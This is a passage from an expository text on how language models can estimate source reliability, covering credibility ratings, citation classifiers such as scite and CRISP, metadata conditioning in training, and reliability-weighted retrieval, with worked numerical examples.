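The news scores come from earlier research that combined six sets of ratings by experts, including media organisations and fact-checkers. The combined score is the first principal component, the single scale that captures most of what the six have in common. A model trained on these ratings learns the raters' judgment, including any political or cultural bias they share. The six sets broadly agreed, so the score doesn't depend on one organisation's opinion, but agreement is weaker evidence if the raters have similar backgrounds, just as it is for AI agents with the same base model.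 The ratings also describe whole sites, so they can't identify a false article in a good newspaper.

The credible-or-not labels combine several meanings of "credible", which is a different problem. Security researchers who list phishing sites are looking for different things from fact-checkers who list misleading outlets. A model trained only on the misinformation labels got 47.1% right on the full test, which is worse than giving every site the same answer.

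New and isolated sites are at a disadvantage too. By default, the researchers left sites out of the graph if they had fewer than three links, to save computing time and because people seldom look for such sites. A developer could rate these sites from their text alone, but the ratings would be less accurate.

### Reading what citations say

The sentences in which later papers cite a scientific paper are another source of evidence about its reliability. The company scite uses a language model to classify each citation as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or merely mentioning it. A researcher can then see, for example, that 12 of a paper's 200 citations support it and 3 contrast with it.

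Josh Nicholson and colleagues at scite described the system in 2021, when it had classed about 93% of citations as mentioning, 6.5% as supporting and 0.8% as contrasting. The classifier recognised mentions well but was less reliable on the two rare classes, which matter most. An F-score combines the share of a classifier's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The classifier scored roughly 0.65 for supporting citations and 0.6 for contrasting ones.

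An independent test found that scite missed more criticism. In 2023 Caitlin Bakker and colleagues compared scite's labels with their own for 98 citations of retracted papers in systematic reviews. They judged 42 to be supporting and 17 contrasting, while scite labelled two as supporting, none as contrasting and the rest as mentioning. The sample is small and unusual, and newer language models may do better. But if less than 1% of citations are contrasting, even a perfect classifier will often find none for a paper with 100 citations.

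In the conference papers that Liu and colleagues studied, about 19% of the citations were contrasting. Part of this gap probably comes from different definitions, since authors in that field often contrast their method with earlier ones without suggesting that the earlier results were wrong. Counts of contrasting citations are therefore hard to compare across fields.

Other tools estimate how much a citation mattered. *CRISP* (Collison, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) gives a language model all of a paper's references, together with the sentences that cite them, and has it rank the references by their impact on the paper. It does this three times with the references in random order, because models tend to favour certain positions in a list, and takes the most common label. With GPT-5.1, the method agreed with human labels 78.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for an earlier method that examined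 each reference separately.

Only about a third of the citations in this test seem to have been impactful, so a program that always answered "not impactful" would have been right about 67% of the time. The tool's 78.6% improves on the earlier method but is only about 12 points above that baseline. A citation can also be impactful without the cited result being well supported. A paper may depend heavily on an earlier result that later proves false, and the tool would then correctly rank that citation highly.

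If such labels began to affect careers or search rankings, authors could word their citations to get favorable ones. Collison and colleagues warn that impact scores could encourage this. Members of a citation ring could write "our results confirm" as easily as they could add a bare reference. Reading the citing sentence is still better than counting citations, because a person can check whether the citing paper has any data of its own. In Greenberg's study of the muscle disease claim, that check would have separated the few papers with evidence from the many that repeated the claim.

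### Training models on where text came from

During ordinary training, a language model is given the text of a page without its address, so it can't easily link a claim to the site it came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Tianyu Gao and colleagues tested a method they call MeCo. They put the site's address in front of each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so the finished model would also work without addresses.

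A model with 1.6 billion parameters then matched the average benchmark score of an ordinary model with a third less training data. This gain in efficiency and benchmark accuracy doesn't show that the model learned which sites are reliable. Replacing the addresses with meaningless codes worked about as well, which suggests that the benefit comes mainly from grouping documents by source.

The addresses can also steer the model after training. Adding "wikipedia.org" to a prompt reduced harmful output, and adding "factquizmaster.com" improved answers to common-knowledge questions. Gao and colleagues made up the second address, so the model must have been responding to what the name suggested rather than to the site's record. A forger could exploit this by choosing a trustworthy-sounding name.

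Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested more directly whether a model can learn to rely on dependable sources, in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024). Their experiment had three stages:

1. They trained a model on definitions that linked made-up names to well-known people, together with questions and answers about those names. One random tag marked definitions that agreed with the answers, and another marked definitions that did not.
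2. They trained the model on new definitions with the same two tags, but without any questions.
3. They asked about the new names. The model made more use of the definitions that carried the dependable tag.

Nobody told the model what the tags meant. In the first stage, it learned that text with one of the tags was more useful, and this changed how much it learned from similar text later. The result is encouraging because it concerns what the model treats as true, not just its benchmark score. But in the artificial data the researchers used, the dependable tag always marked definitions that agreed with the other training text. On the web, sites that repeat a popular myth also agree with one another. The effect could therefore favour conventional sources over correct ones, unless the training data included enough checked answers.

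### Weighing sources in an answer

A system that retrieves documents can apply a reliability score when it answers. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024), Jeongyeon Hwang and colleagues combined retrieval with truth discovery, which here means asking many sources the same set of questions, then alternating between estimating the correct answers and estimating each source's reliability. This requires no labels. For a new question, their system retrieves relevant documents from a few of the most reliable sources and takes a vote weighted by reliability.

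A vote weighted by accuracy can let an accurate minority win. On a yes-or-no question, a source that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 of being right, and one that is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1. If their errors are independent, the better source outweighs five weaker ones that disagree with it, since 1.5⁵ is about 7.6, but not six, since 1.5⁶ is about 11.4.

Hwang and colleagues built a benchmark with sources of different reliability, and their system did better on it than ordinary retrieval because it was more resistant to false documents. But a constructed test can't show how often real sources share errors, and the method is circular in the same way as other forms of truth discovery.

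A possibly simpler approach is to let the model judge the sources itself. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models in nearly 670,000 trials. They asked a question with a numerical answer, told the model that a named news site gave a particular figure, and asked again. They used 132 sites, chosen so that popular and obscure ones were equally common among the reliable and the unreliable. They rated reliability using the same combined scores as CrediBench.

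The researchers measured whether a model changed its answer more when a claim came from a reliable site, and whether it changed its answer more when the claim was closer to the truth than its first answer. If the true figure is 60 and the model first answers 40, adopting a claim of 60 would reduce its error by 20, while adopting a claim of 120 would increase it by 40. The models scored close to chance on both measures. They relied on a site's popularity about twice as much as on its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at moving towards true claims but no better at favouring reliable sites.

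Oddly, the test made reliable sites as likely as unreliable ones to give a false figure. A model that ignored the site's name was therefore no less accurate, although it was given no information that would reveal this. Simple instructions, such as asking the model to rate the source before reconsidering its answer, improved the results. Ashkinaze and colleagues show a weakness in how models use source names by default, and at least part of it seems easy to fix.

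Weighing sources better may still do little to make a model's answers to familiar questions more truthful. In a small experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model rated the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before revising its answers to TruthfulQA, and its score rose from 85.03 to 85.19. If the score is a percentage of all 817 questions, the model improved by about one question. Ratings would probably matter more for obscure topics.

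Any system that favours sources with a good record risks shutting out new ones. A developer can reduce this risk by starting each source with an average record and updating it as claims are checked. Suppose a new site starts with the equivalent of eight correct claims and two wrong ones. If its first three checked claims are correct, its estimated reliability rises to 11/13, or 85%, and if all three are wrong, it falls to 8/13, or 62%. An established site with 300 correct claims out of 300 would score 308/310, or 99%. This method lets the system use new sites, but a forger can open a new site whenever an old one's score falls, so the starting score can't be too high.
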